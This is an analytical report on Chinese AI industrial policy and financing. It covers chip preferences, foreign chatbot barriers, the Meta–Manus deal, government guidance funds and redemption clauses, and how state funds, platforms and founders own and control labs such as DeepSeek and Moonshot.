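Chinese officials seem to recognise the difference in quality between Chinese and Nvidia chips. The Information reported that they would allow some Nvidia H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. This is a sensible way to limit the harm of favouring weaker chips, since inference is usually easier to move to a new chip than training. Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models in China, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

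The infant-industry argument is weaker when suppliers can't meet the demand they already have. Centres with Huawei's chips are running almost full, so more orders would mostly lengthen the queue. Keeping Nvidia out could still encourage investment in new factories, because their owners would otherwise worry that American chips might return in large numbers after a trade deal. The platforms' order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards suggests that this worry is realistic, since the whole Chinese market for accelerators was about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026.

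Huawei's growth doesn't yet meet Mill's condition, because American and Chinese restrictions were holding back its main rival, Nvidia, at the time. Sales abroad in competition with Nvidia would be better evidence. An end date for the preferences would also help, as it did in the shipbuilding simulations, but Beijing's 2027 goal was a target for self-sufficiency and set no date for ending the subsidies.

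### Why foreign AI services are largely absent

ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available in mainland China, and both the Chinese government and the developers are responsible. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover any service offered to the public in the mainland, wherever the developer is based. A public chatbot normally needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and it must follow Chinese censorship rules. The CAC can have network operators block foreign services that don't comply.

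American companies also turn Chinese customers away. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere, citing security risks. American export controls have mainly covered chips and chipmaking equipment, so these bans have largely been the companies' own policy.

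Either barrier alone would keep most of these services out, so it is hard to say how much protection the Chinese rules provide. If the CAC dropped its requirements, Anthropic's own policy would still prevent Chinese users from opening accounts.

Foreign open-weight models are harder to exclude. A Chinese company can download one and use it internally without a filing, because the 2023 rules apply only to services for the public. Chinese labs therefore still face some foreign competition for business customers who can run a model themselves. The barriers to foreign chatbots protect every Chinese lab, so their main effect on domestic competition may be to let weak labs survive longer.

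### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move let it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

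Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The following spring the Chinese government blocked the deal on national security grounds, and the NDRC ordered Meta to undo it. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. The South China Morning Post story *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus said it would delete some users' data as part of its return to independence.

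The chip rules protect sales of Chinese chips, while the Manus decision protected Chinese control of a company and its technology. China's planning agency made that decision on security grounds, so it isn't evidence that the competition regulator acts against dominant firms. The decision did keep Manus as a separate competitor, but founders also learned from it that moving to Singapore may not free them to sell to an American company, which makes starting an AI company in China less rewarding.

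In October 2026 Manus raised more than $500 million from other investors and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. A less famous start-up might struggle to do the same. With fewer American buyers and investors, it would depend more on Chinese platforms and state funds.

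## Government guidance funds: how public money becomes venture capital

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that the state seeds with public money to draw private money into sectors it favours. It buys shares in companies, or in other funds that do. China has more than 2,000 guidance funds, many of them local, so an AI start-up has a lot of possible backers. But the funds crowd into the same industries, and investors' contracts can force a young company to find a buyer or list on a stock market within a few years.

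### From the Finance Ministry to a start-up

In December 2025 the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan of central government money. It has three tiers, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), and a yuan passes through them like this:

1. The Finance Ministry puts the yuan into a national fund company. The government sets the policy direction, and the ministry will judge the fund on policy results and compliance, not on the profit or loss of a single project or year (Zhu 2025, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*).
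2. The national company invests the yuan in one of three regional funds, which cover Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. Local governments, state-owned enterprises and financial institutions add money of their own.
3. A professional manager chooses sub-funds for the regional fund to invest in. By July 2026 CICC Capital, which does this for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, had preliminary deals with nine sub-fund managers, National Business Daily reports. One was the private firm Northern Light Venture Capital.
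4. The sub-fund's manager picks a company and buys a stake. At least 70 percent of the money has to go to companies at the seed or early stage.

Each regional fund is worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025), so the three hold at least 150 billion. Officials expect them to invest in more than 600 sub-funds, whose average size can't exceed 1 billion yuan (Ouyang 2025, *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*). If 600 sub-funds reached that size and the regional funds invested only through them, the money would grow as follows:

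100 billion (central) → 150 billion (regional funds) → 600 billion (sub-funds)

One yuan from the ministry would have become six by the time it reached a company. If a sub-fund paid 12 million yuan for a stake in an AI start-up, only 2 million of that would be central government money. (The official target is 1 trillion yuan, which would take 1,000 sub-funds of that size or a count that includes other investors in the same companies.)

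The other 10 million yuan may not be private. Chinese officials say they want to attract "social capital", and a translator's note to the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* on government investment funds (2025) explains that the term also covers state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. A regional fund cannot be the largest investor in a sub-fund, but a city or a state-owned company could be.

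### Who chooses the companies

Chinese venture funds are usually partnerships. The limited partners supply most of the money, while the general partner runs the fund, picks the companies and normally takes a fee and a share of the profits. Limited partners in Western funds mostly stay out of individual deals. Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that guidance funds are often more involved. Some require the manager to consult them on every decision, and some veto companies or choose them directly. Officials can therefore choose a sub-fund's investments even when it is privately managed.

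Local officials want investments that help their own area, so they often attach a reinvestment requirement (*fantou*), which obliges the fund or its companies to bring a set amount of money back to the local economy. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion and requires 1.5 yuan of local investment for every yuan it contributes. The manager then has to invest 300 million yuan in that city. If three cities contribute the same amount on the same terms, they supply 600 million yuan but determine where 900 million is invested. The manager can invest only the remaining 100 million wherever the best companies are.

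Officials also want results soon because, as Wang notes, they change posts every three to five years. If a lab needs seven years to earn money, an official's successor will probably get the credit. A new office or factory can open before the next promotion review, so a start-up may spend money on a local branch that it would otherwise have spent on chips or researchers.

Fund managers dislike these conditions but need the money. In a 2026 Securities Times survey of more than 100 venture capital firms, 75 percent complained that reinvestment and local investment demands were too high, and 53 percent complained that decisions took too long. But 75 percent planned to raise money mainly from provincial, city and other local state investors over the next year. If they could consider only investment performance, 62 percent said they would rather raise money from commercially run funds.

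The central government has tried to loosen the funds' local ties. The State Council's 2025 guidelines bar governments from setting up investment funds to attract companies to their area, and they encourage governments to cut or drop reinvestment ratios. The national venture fund has no mandatory ratio, and Shenzhen's angel fund has removed its ratio for the earliest investments. Cities still have local reasons to join sub-funds, though. In November 2026 the development zone in Hohhot agreed to launch a fund with a Shanghai venture firm, and its head told Yicai, in *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*, that the goal was to develop industries suited to local resources and plans.

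### Redemption clauses

A redemption clause lets an investor make a company buy back its shares, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include one, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of those deals. By these figures, slightly more than half of all deals put the founder's own assets at risk.

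Suppose a fund invests 30 million yuan in an AI start-up, which promises to list within five years or buy the shares back with 8 percent simple interest. If it misses the deadline, it owes

30 million × (1 + 0.08 × 5) = 42 million yuan

By then the company has probably spent the original 30 million on computing and salaries. If the founder gave a guarantee, the investor can pursue the founder's property, and Wang reports that founders who can't pay have ended up on a national debtor blacklist. The investor now has much of the protection of a lender, though it would also have made a large profit if the company had done well.

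China's Supreme People's Court has made this more urgent with guidance that investors must use a buyback right within six months of the missed target. An investor who gives the company another two years risks losing the right. Each investor also wants to claim before the others, while there is still money left, so a company that could have repaid one fund over several years may face demands from all its investors at once.

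State funds have another reason to want such clauses, because officials can get into trouble for losing public money. This is starting to change. Some local rules now allow a fund to lose its entire investment in a single project, according to National Business Daily, and 57 percent of the guidance funds set up since 2025 let their sub-funds last more than ten years. It is unclear whether this tolerance will continue after large losses.

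Some state investors have been patient. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 2018 funding round for the speech-recognition company Unisound, which didn't list until June 2025 (Zhantou Guancha 2026, *AI Project Investment Statistics*).

### The main funds

The best-known total for guidance funds is 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion, by the end of 2024. Wang takes it from the research firm Zero2IPO, which counted 2,178 funds. The total measures committed capital, which investors have promised but not necessarily paid. It falls to 6.44 trillion yuan if partnerships that build infrastructure are excluded. National Business Daily gives a much narrower count of 346 guidance funds managing 3.05 trillion yuan in mid-2026.

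Guidance funds can collect far less money than planned. Zhantou Guancha reports that investors have paid in 30.1 billion yuan of the China Internet Investment Fund's planned 100 billion. At least 36 of the 100 companies the fund has backed work on AI. The CAC, the agency that handles chatbot filings, helped found the fund and oversees some of these companies.

Three national vehicles matter most for AI:

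| Fund | Started | Size (yuan) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund" | 2014, with new phases in 2019 and 2024 | 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | AI only |
| National venture guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion from the central government | Young technology companies |

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has mostly built up leading firms. Wang says that its first phase supported national champions along the supply chain, such as SMIC in chip manufacturing, YMTC in memory and NAURA in equipment. A chip plant costs so much that spreading the money across many small manufacturers would probably have produced nothing useful. But by backing leading firms, the state has also helped to concentrate the part of the industry that was already hardest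 for newcomers to enter.

The Big Fund's third phase supplied 60 billion of the national AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan, so adding the two funds together would count the same money twice. The AI fund has been slow to invest. After 21 months, Zhantou Guancha could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of investments, or 9 percent of its capital. The true figure is probably higher because the fund doesn't publish its holdings. Its known investments include DeepSeek and iFlytek, a listed company that develops speech recognition and language models, although Wang describes the fund as one for early-stage ventures.

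By mid-2026, guidance funds as a group had paid back 0.79 yuan for each yuan investors had paid in, compared with 0.88 for commercially run funds of funds, according to a survey of 97 fund managers reported by National Business Daily. They have yet to sell many of their investments, so they could still make a profit. Lower returns would also be reasonable if the funds created benefits that don't show up in their accounts, such as suppliers and skilled workers available to other companies.

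### How the state came to supply most of the money

Foreign investors financed much of China's first generation of internet companies. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018, according to Wang, but only roughly 20 percent by 2023. Dollar funds raised nearly 14 percent of new venture money in 2021 and barely 1 percent by early 2025. An American order issued in August 2023 restricted investment in Chinese AI and chip companies starting in January 2025, but many firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations before it took effect.

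Private Chinese funding was also shrinking. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been its largest domestic source, and the later campaign against the large platforms put further pressure on private funding. American threats to delist Chinese companies closed off a popular way for investors to cash out. China's total equity investment fell for four years in a row, to 638.1 billion yuan in 2024 (China Banking News 2025, *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*).

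The state's share of investment can rise a lot just because other investors cut back. If the state invests 60 billion yuan and others invest 40 billion, the state's share is 60 percent. If the others cut their investment to 13 billion and the state still invests 60 billion, its share rises to 82 percent.

Estimates of the actual share range from 41 to more than 90 percent. The highest comes from *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), which uses figures from the data provider Zerone. The financial site CFi gives a figure for the money that state-backed managers control.

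| State share | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 2025 | Committed capital from all state-affiliated investors | Chen |
| 82% | 2024 | New contributions from state-owned limited partners | Wang |
| 71% | First half of 2026 | Capital run by managers with state backing | CFi |
| 58% | First half of 2026 | Institutions' commitments that came from guidance funds and state-owned enterprises | Securities Times |
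| 41% | First half of 2026 | New contributions from state investment platforms | National Business Daily |

Most of the differences between estimates of the state's share probably come from definitions. In a hypothetical fund of 100 million yuan with a private manager, a city investment platform put in 40 million, a state-owned manufacturer 20 million, a state bank's investment arm 15 million and a private company 25 million. The state's share is 40 percent if only the platform counts as the state, 60 percent if the manufacturer is added and 75 percent if the bank's investment arm is added too. If the share is measured by who manages the money, it is zero.

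Zerone produced both the 58 percent figure and the figure of over 90 percent, so the drop between them is unlikely to mean that private investors suddenly came back. It is safer to track change over time within a single series, such as Zerone's broad measure, which Chen reports rose from just under 79 percent in 2021 to more than 90 percent in 2025.

State-backed managers make up 35 percent of all managers but run 71 percent of the capital, and it has become harder for independent managers to start. In June 2026, no private-equity or venture capital manager registered with the industry association, the first such month since registration began 12 years earlier (Yue 2026, *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem*). Local regulators must now vet new teams before they can register. The regulators ask who will invest, but investors want to know whether the team will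 be approved, which is less of a problem for a team with a state-owned parent because it already has an investor to name.

### What happened to AI firms that got state money

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of these investments. The researchers combined two commercial investment databases with company registration records from 2000 to 2023. Because 73 percent of the government money went through intermediate funds, they traced it through up to four layers of ownership. This let them link over 90 percent of the money to companies that produce goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. They compared this data with 331,302 records of private investment.

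One study identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in registration records for keywords. These included "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so the resulting category of 1.4 million firms is far broader than AI labs. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of these firms. AI made up 23 percent of government funds' investment and 21 percent of private funds' investment, so the government funds were not unusually focused on AI.

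Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread more like AI firms, with somewhat more than their share in poor provinces. In less developed regions, a larger share of the government money also came from funds in the firm's own area. Beraja and colleagues think this helps founders who can't easily move to Beijing or Shanghai because of China's restrictions on internal migration.

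Government funds also chose firms with weaker records. The researchers counted the major AI software products each firm had made before it received investment, and found that privately backed firms had made about three times as many as government-backed firms. After the investment, the government-backed firms grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but they still produced less in total. For example, a hypothetical government-backed firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while a privately backed firm that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products.

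Firms backed by a local fund did better than those backed by a fund from elsewhere, even though the two groups looked similar at the start. This was true of both government and private funds, which suggests that investors know things about nearby companies that don't appear in the data.

Of the 9,623 AI firms, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of those. Private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. The link was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treated the government's choice of a firm as useful information, especially when they knew little else about it.

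### Why this doesn't prove that the funding worked

The 71 percent covers only firms that eventually received both government money and private venture capital. Another 5,508 firms had government money but no private venture capital by 2023. If the 71 percent applies to all 4,115 jointly funded firms, about 2,920 of them received government money first. Of the roughly 8,430 firms that received government money first or alone, only about 35 percent had therefore attracted private investors by 2023. This is a rough calculation, and some of the younger firms may have attracted private investors since.

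The faster growth could also have other causes:

- Fund managers may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. The results for local funds suggest that they had information which the researchers did not.
- Growth rates favour firms that start from a low base.
- A firm with a state shareholder may also get grants, cheap premises and government contracts. Any of these could raise its output, or reassure a private investor.
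- Software counts don't measure quality or sales. A company may release several minor products because a subsidy programme rewards them.
- The investment databases rely heavily on public disclosures, which may over-represent successful deals.

The researchers present their results as descriptive facts and call for more evidence on whether the returns justify the money. They also warn that officials' discretion over these funds creates a risk of corruption and political capture. A stronger test would compare firms close to a fund's cut-off, as researchers did with Innofund grants, or examine cities whose funds grew for reasons unrelated to local AI companies.

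Only about 20 percent of the government funds' AI transactions in the study were direct. The rest went through other funds, including private ones, so a private manager may have chosen the company even when state money came first.

The data end in mid-2023, so they cover little of the wave of language-model companies that followed ChatGPT. These companies need far more money than a typical software firm.

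### Many entrants in the same few sectors

Guidance funds do well on one condition that Aghion and colleagues found important, because they support many firms, including young ones. They also invest in places that private funds neglect, so founders have more cities to choose from.

But these funds respond to the same signals. In November 2023, the MIIT published guidelines that called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities followed with their own plans and funds. Wang reports that more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years, and that start-ups making robots and similar AI-driven machines raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Private managers also invest in officially supported sectors, partly because start-ups there are more likely to raise their next round. In the Securities Times survey, 75 percent of venture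 firms named AI as a main target for the next one or two years.

Beijing is trying to reduce the duplication. Under trial rules that the NDRC issued in January 2026, provinces must list their priority sectors, funds should avoid following trends blindly, and overlapping funds should change direction or merge. However, the rules also direct every fund to choose industries that fit national plans and the national catalogue of encouraged industries, so provinces will probably keep making similar choices.

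Wang argues that wasteful spending can still build an industry. About 500 electric-vehicle ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had costs low enough to compete abroad, and BYD overtook Tesla in battery-electric sales in 2025. On this view, guidance funds pay for many attempts, and most of the companies later fail in the market. That would avoid protected monopolies if cities let their own companies fail.

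Difficulty raising mid-sized investments may be a bigger problem for competition than barriers to entry. National Business Daily reports that in the first half of 2026, the smallest deals (up to 10 million yuan) and the largest (over 1 billion yuan) both grew as a share of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, while most sizes in between lost share. New companies can get started and established leaders can raise huge sums, but companies that have a working product and are not yet well known have more trouble raising money. These companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

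Such a company may also be close to the deadline in its redemption clauses. Listing has become easier, particularly in Hong Kong. *Investment Nearly Triples, Exits Fall 9%* (Qi, 2026) reports that private-equity exits through stock-market listings rose by 50 percent in the first half of 2026, but exits of all kinds fell by 9 percent while new private-equity deals nearly tripled. Many more investors will therefore want their money back in the next few years. A start-up that can't list or repay them will have to look for a buyer, and the large platforms are among the few companies that can afford a start-up with heavy computing costs.

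## Who owns the AI labs: state funds, platforms and founders

The large platforms and the state both own shares in China's leading independent AI labs, often in the same ones, but the founders have mostly kept control. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026 while nearly all its outside investors gave up their voting rights.

| Lab | Early money | Later investors | Who controls it |
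|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state investors | The founder |
| Moonshot | Venture funds and platforms | Meituan, China Mobile, the national AI fund | The founder runs it, but the split of votes isn't public |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Venture funds, platforms and, at Zhipu, city-owned companies | Stock-market investors | The founders have large blocks of votes |
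| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Local governments | None | Government |

### How much DeepSeek raised

DeepSeek started in 2023 as the AI unit of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and took no outside money until 2026, when it raised two rounds within a few months. The reported amounts come from unnamed people close to the deals, and by late November DeepSeek still hadn't disclosed the size of the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

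| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported size (yuan) | 50–51 billion | 100–105.5 billion |
| Reported valuation afterwards (yuan) | 330–400 billion | 615.5 billion |
| Tencent's investment (yuan) | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

The most detailed account of the autumn round is The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarised. Company registry filings support its total of 105.5 billion yuan. Most investors bought in through a partnership, and the registry puts Tencent's share of that partnership at 9.5653 percent, as Yang Xiaoxiao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Closes*. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, the partnership raised

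10 billion / 0.095653 = 104.5 billion yuan

The national AI fund put in about another 1 billion directly, which brings the total to 105.5 billion.

The June figures can be checked in a similar way. East Money's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Closes* (2026) reports that the outside investors' partnership received 8.52 percent of DeepSeek and the national AI fund 0.28 percent. At the same price per share, the partnership must have paid about 30 times as much as the fund, or roughly 30 billion yuan. Adding the fund's roughly 1 billion and the 20 billion that Liang personally invested brings the round to about 51 billion.

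DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partway through, partly because chips were getting more expensive. Zhidongxi reports that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising. At the higher price, the whole round would buy about 5,550 servers.

### How Liang keeps control

Limited partnerships separate the money from the votes:

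1. An investor such as Tencent puts its money into a partnership, not into DeepSeek itself.
2. The partnership buys shares in DeepSeek.
3. A company called Hangzhou Chengce, 99 percent owned by Liang, runs the partnership as its general partner. It supplied only 0.0001 percent of the capital in the autumn partnership, according to Zhidongxi's *31 Institutions Invest in DeepSeek* (2026).
4. The general partner decides how to vote the shares. The investors get their part of any profit but no say.

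IThome's *DeepSeek's New 100-Billion-Yuan Round Closes* (2026) estimates that Liang himself holds about 67.42 percent of the shares. The two partnerships hold roughly another 24 percent, so Liang can probably vote about 92 percent. His own shares are just over the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for mergers, new share issues and changes to a company's articles.

The other terms also favour the founder. Investors in the June round agreed not to sell their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists earlier. Liang's team checked who was behind each investing fund, according to Chen Jia's *DeepSeek Completes Record 50-Billion-Yuan Funding* (2026). Yang Xiaoxiao reports that in the autumn, investors who asked for better conditions were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, and one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure.

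State investors that did join in the autumn had to accept the same terms. Guo Wenqing (2026), in *Who Are the 31 Investors in DeepSeek's Second Round?*, reports that the partnership's investors again have no votes. Judging by their shares of the partnership, China Mobile and CITIC Securities each paid about 8 billion yuan and China Telecom about 3 billion. Including the stakes of China Life and some smaller state-linked investors, the state now owns around 5 percent of DeepSeek, but it can vote only the national AI fund's shares, which are less than half a percent.

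### What 0.28 percent gives the state

The national AI fund, which gets nearly all its money from the Big Fund for chips, paid about 980 million yuan for its first stake. That implies a valuation of

980 million / 0.0028 = 350 billion yuan

The registry figure is rounded, so the true valuation lies between about 344 and 356 billion yuan. This is evidence against the 400 billion yuan that a source gave Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. At that valuation, the fund would have received a stake of only about 0.25 percent.

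The fund invested roughly the same amount in the autumn. New shares diluted its first stake to about 0.23 percent and the second purchase added 0.16 percentage points, so it now holds about 0.39 percent.

The fund got better terms than the other investors. Chen Jia reports that only the fund bought shares directly, with a vote and no lock-up. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for about a third of the June partnership, or 2.84 percent of DeepSeek, which is almost the same price per share as the fund paid. The fund therefore seems to have paid nothing extra for its vote or its freedom to sell. As a direct shareholder, it also has a legal right to inspect the company's accounts.

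But the fund has far less than the 10 percent of votes needed to call a shareholders' meeting, and it can't block any decision that Liang supports. If DeepSeek paid out 10 billion yuan in dividends, the fund would receive 39 million.

A small state holding can carry more power when a contract gives it special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The reports on DeepSeek mention a vote for the national AI fund but no board seat or veto. Officials have much stronger ways to influence DeepSeek. They decide whether it can import Nvidia chips, and they will have a say in whether it can list in Shanghai. *31 Investors in DeepSeek Surface* (Liu, 2026) says the company hopes to list there in 2027.

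### The national AI fund at Moonshot

Moonshot has relied on outside investors since its early days. Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) own shares, and Meituan, China Mobile and the private-equity firm CPE joined in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

More state money followed in July. A vehicle of the national social security fund became a shareholder in Moonshot, Bianews reported from registry data, and the national AI fund led the company's next funding round, according to Zhantou Guancha. National Business Daily puts that round at more than $3.5 billion and Moonshot's value afterwards at $35 billion. The round's investors therefore got about 10 percent of Moonshot in total, and the AI fund got only part of that.

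A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, and the others join on those terms. So the fund probably had more influence over this deal than over DeepSeek's first round, where Liang set the terms and was the largest investor. Jiang notes earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead that round. But leading a round does not mean running the company. The directors National Business Daily named in late July were the founder, Yang Zhilin, and two other company insiders.

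Moonshot may have wanted the state's approval as much as its money. DoNews's *Moonshot Is Adjusting Its Corporate Structure* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the lab was bringing in state-backed investors, hoping regulators would then let it list in Hong Kong. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the lab also had to unwind the overseas holding company through which it had raised dollars. If state shareholders do make a listing easier, their investment benefits a lab beyond the cash it provides, and labs without such shareholders have a harder time raising money.

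### Zhipu and MiniMax after listing

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and several local governments invested in it before it listed. In March 2025 alone, companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan were also early backers. Because Zhipu has owners in several cities, it is harder for any one city to treat it as its own local champion.

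The platforms matter more at MiniMax. Before the company listed, Alibaba owned about 14 percent of it and Tencent owned less than 3 percent, although the founders have shares with extra votes.

These holdings become less permanent once a lab goes public. Jiang put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion in mid-June, while China Money Network put it at $66 billion in early September. Zhidongxi attributes part of the fall in both labs' share prices to early investors selling after their lock-ups ended. A city fund that needs its money back can sell its shares on the market instead of forcing the lab to find a buyer, which eases the pressure from redemption clauses. But a platform can also buy the shares that others sell.

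### Laboratories that governments founded

Some AI labs have no private owners. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a 2024 analysis by MERICS, a German think tank on China. The lab has its own open model, PengCheng Mind, but much of its work supports other developers. Its computing infrastructure helped Huawei build the PanGu language models, and it worked with Baidu on a way to train models jointly in the cloud.

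Nobody can buy a laboratory like this, and it has no shareholders who profit if a rival fails. It can still favour particular companies by deciding whom to work with. Peng Cheng worked with Huawei to build a shared computing network, and the lab's model runs on Huawei's software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has influence over national standards for language models, because in 2023 the government put it in charge of a group drafting them. The group's listed members were Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba, and none of the four independent labs discussed here was among them.

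Some researchers wanted these state institutions to do much more. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that competition among a hundred models had scattered the country's computing power. He wanted the state to assemble teams to build a "sovereign-level" model, as it had for nuclear weapons and satellites. That would have come close to choosing a single national champion. By 2026 the national AI fund was instead buying small stakes in several private companies.

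### When a platform is supplier, shareholder and rival

Alibaba rents out computing power, develops its own Qwen models and owns part of Moonshot. In the year to March 2024, it invested about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the lab. According to press reports, it paid about half of this in credits for its own cloud. Later funding rounds have diluted the stake, but Moonshot hasn't published the current figure.

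Paying for shares partly in cloud credits can suit both the platform and the lab. In an invented example, a platform buys shares worth 1 billion yuan with 500 million in cash and 500 million in credits. If the computing time costs the platform 300 million to supply, it gets the shares for 800 million. The lab gets computing power that it might not find elsewhere, which was valuable during the 2024 chip shortage.

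The arrangement also makes the lab more dependent on the platform. The lab can't spend the credits with another supplier, and its engineers adapt their software to the platform's machines, so moving is expensive when the credits run out. The platform can then raise prices or put its own models first in the queue for chips. A lab short of both money and computing power may have to sell itself to the platform. As a shareholder, the platform learns of such trouble early and may have the right to block other buyers.

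No platform has taken over DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax so far, and there are signs that Moonshot isn't captive to one. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host its Kimi model. Moonshot also publishes the model's weights, so any cloud company with enough chips can run it.

The leading labs have also become expensive to buy. The amounts paid for shares in DeepSeek in the autumn imply that the company is worth about 606 billion yuan, nearly eight times Tencent's capital spending in 2025. Smaller labs are at greater risk of being absorbed because they cost less and have fewer other investors to turn to.

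A platform can benefit from investing in a lab without taking it over. Yang Xiaoxiao reports that some of the internet platforms that invested in DeepSeek will also work with it commercially. This could bring DeepSeek's models to many more users, but rival labs might find it harder to get into the same apps. Tencent's two investments give it about 4 percent of DeepSeek. If Tencent's own models cost DeepSeek 100 million yuan in profit, Tencent would lose only about 4 million yuan through its shares, so the stake gives it little reason to compete less.

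### When the same investors own rival labs

Several investors own shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot:

| Investor | Share of DeepSeek | Role at Moonshot | Other interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | About 0.39%, with votes | Led the July 2026 round | Kling, iFlytek |
| China Mobile | About 1.3%, no votes | Invested in May 2026 | Sells computing power, owns part of iFlytek through a fund |
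| Tencent | About 4%, no votes | Earlier backer | Own models and cloud business |
| Meituan | About 0.5%, no votes | Invested in May 2026 | Own models |

Economists call this common ownership. An owner of two rivals loses on one side when the other wins a customer by cutting prices, so it may prefer both to compete less. A standard measure is the weight that a company would give to its rival's profits if its managers served all their voting shareholders:

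Weight = sum of (votes in DeepSeek × share of Moonshot) / sum of (votes in DeepSeek × share of DeepSeek)

The national AI fund has 0.0039 of DeepSeek's votes and at most about 0.10 of Moonshot from the July round, so it adds less than 0.0004 to the top line. Liang has about 0.92 of the votes and 0.67 of the shares, which adds 0.62 to the bottom. If Liang owns no part of Moonshot, the weight is

0.0004 / 0.62 = 0.0006

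DeepSeek would therefore treat one yuan of Moonshot's profit as worth 0.0006 yuan of its own, so it has no real reason to compete less aggressively with Moonshot. The calculation excludes Tencent, China Mobile and Meituan because they can't vote. The same calculation for Moonshot could give a higher figure, but it would require knowing how Moonshot divides its votes.

Favouritism is a bigger worry than softer competition, because the state can help a company without voting any shares. It might also favour one company in its portfolio over another. If a contract that earns 100 million yuan in profit moved from DeepSeek to Moonshot, the national AI fund could gain up to 10 million yuan on its Moonshot shares and would lose only about 0.4 million on its DeepSeek shares.

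China Mobile's choice of AI partners is some evidence of favouritism. In April 2025 it announced an alliance of 21 companies to supply computing power, models and applications. Zhantou Guancha reports that all 21 came from the portfolio of a China Mobile investment fund. Private companies also often work closely with firms they have invested in, and the fund may simply have chosen good suppliers. But China Mobile is a huge state-owned customer, so a company outside the portfolio can lose a lot of business by being left out.

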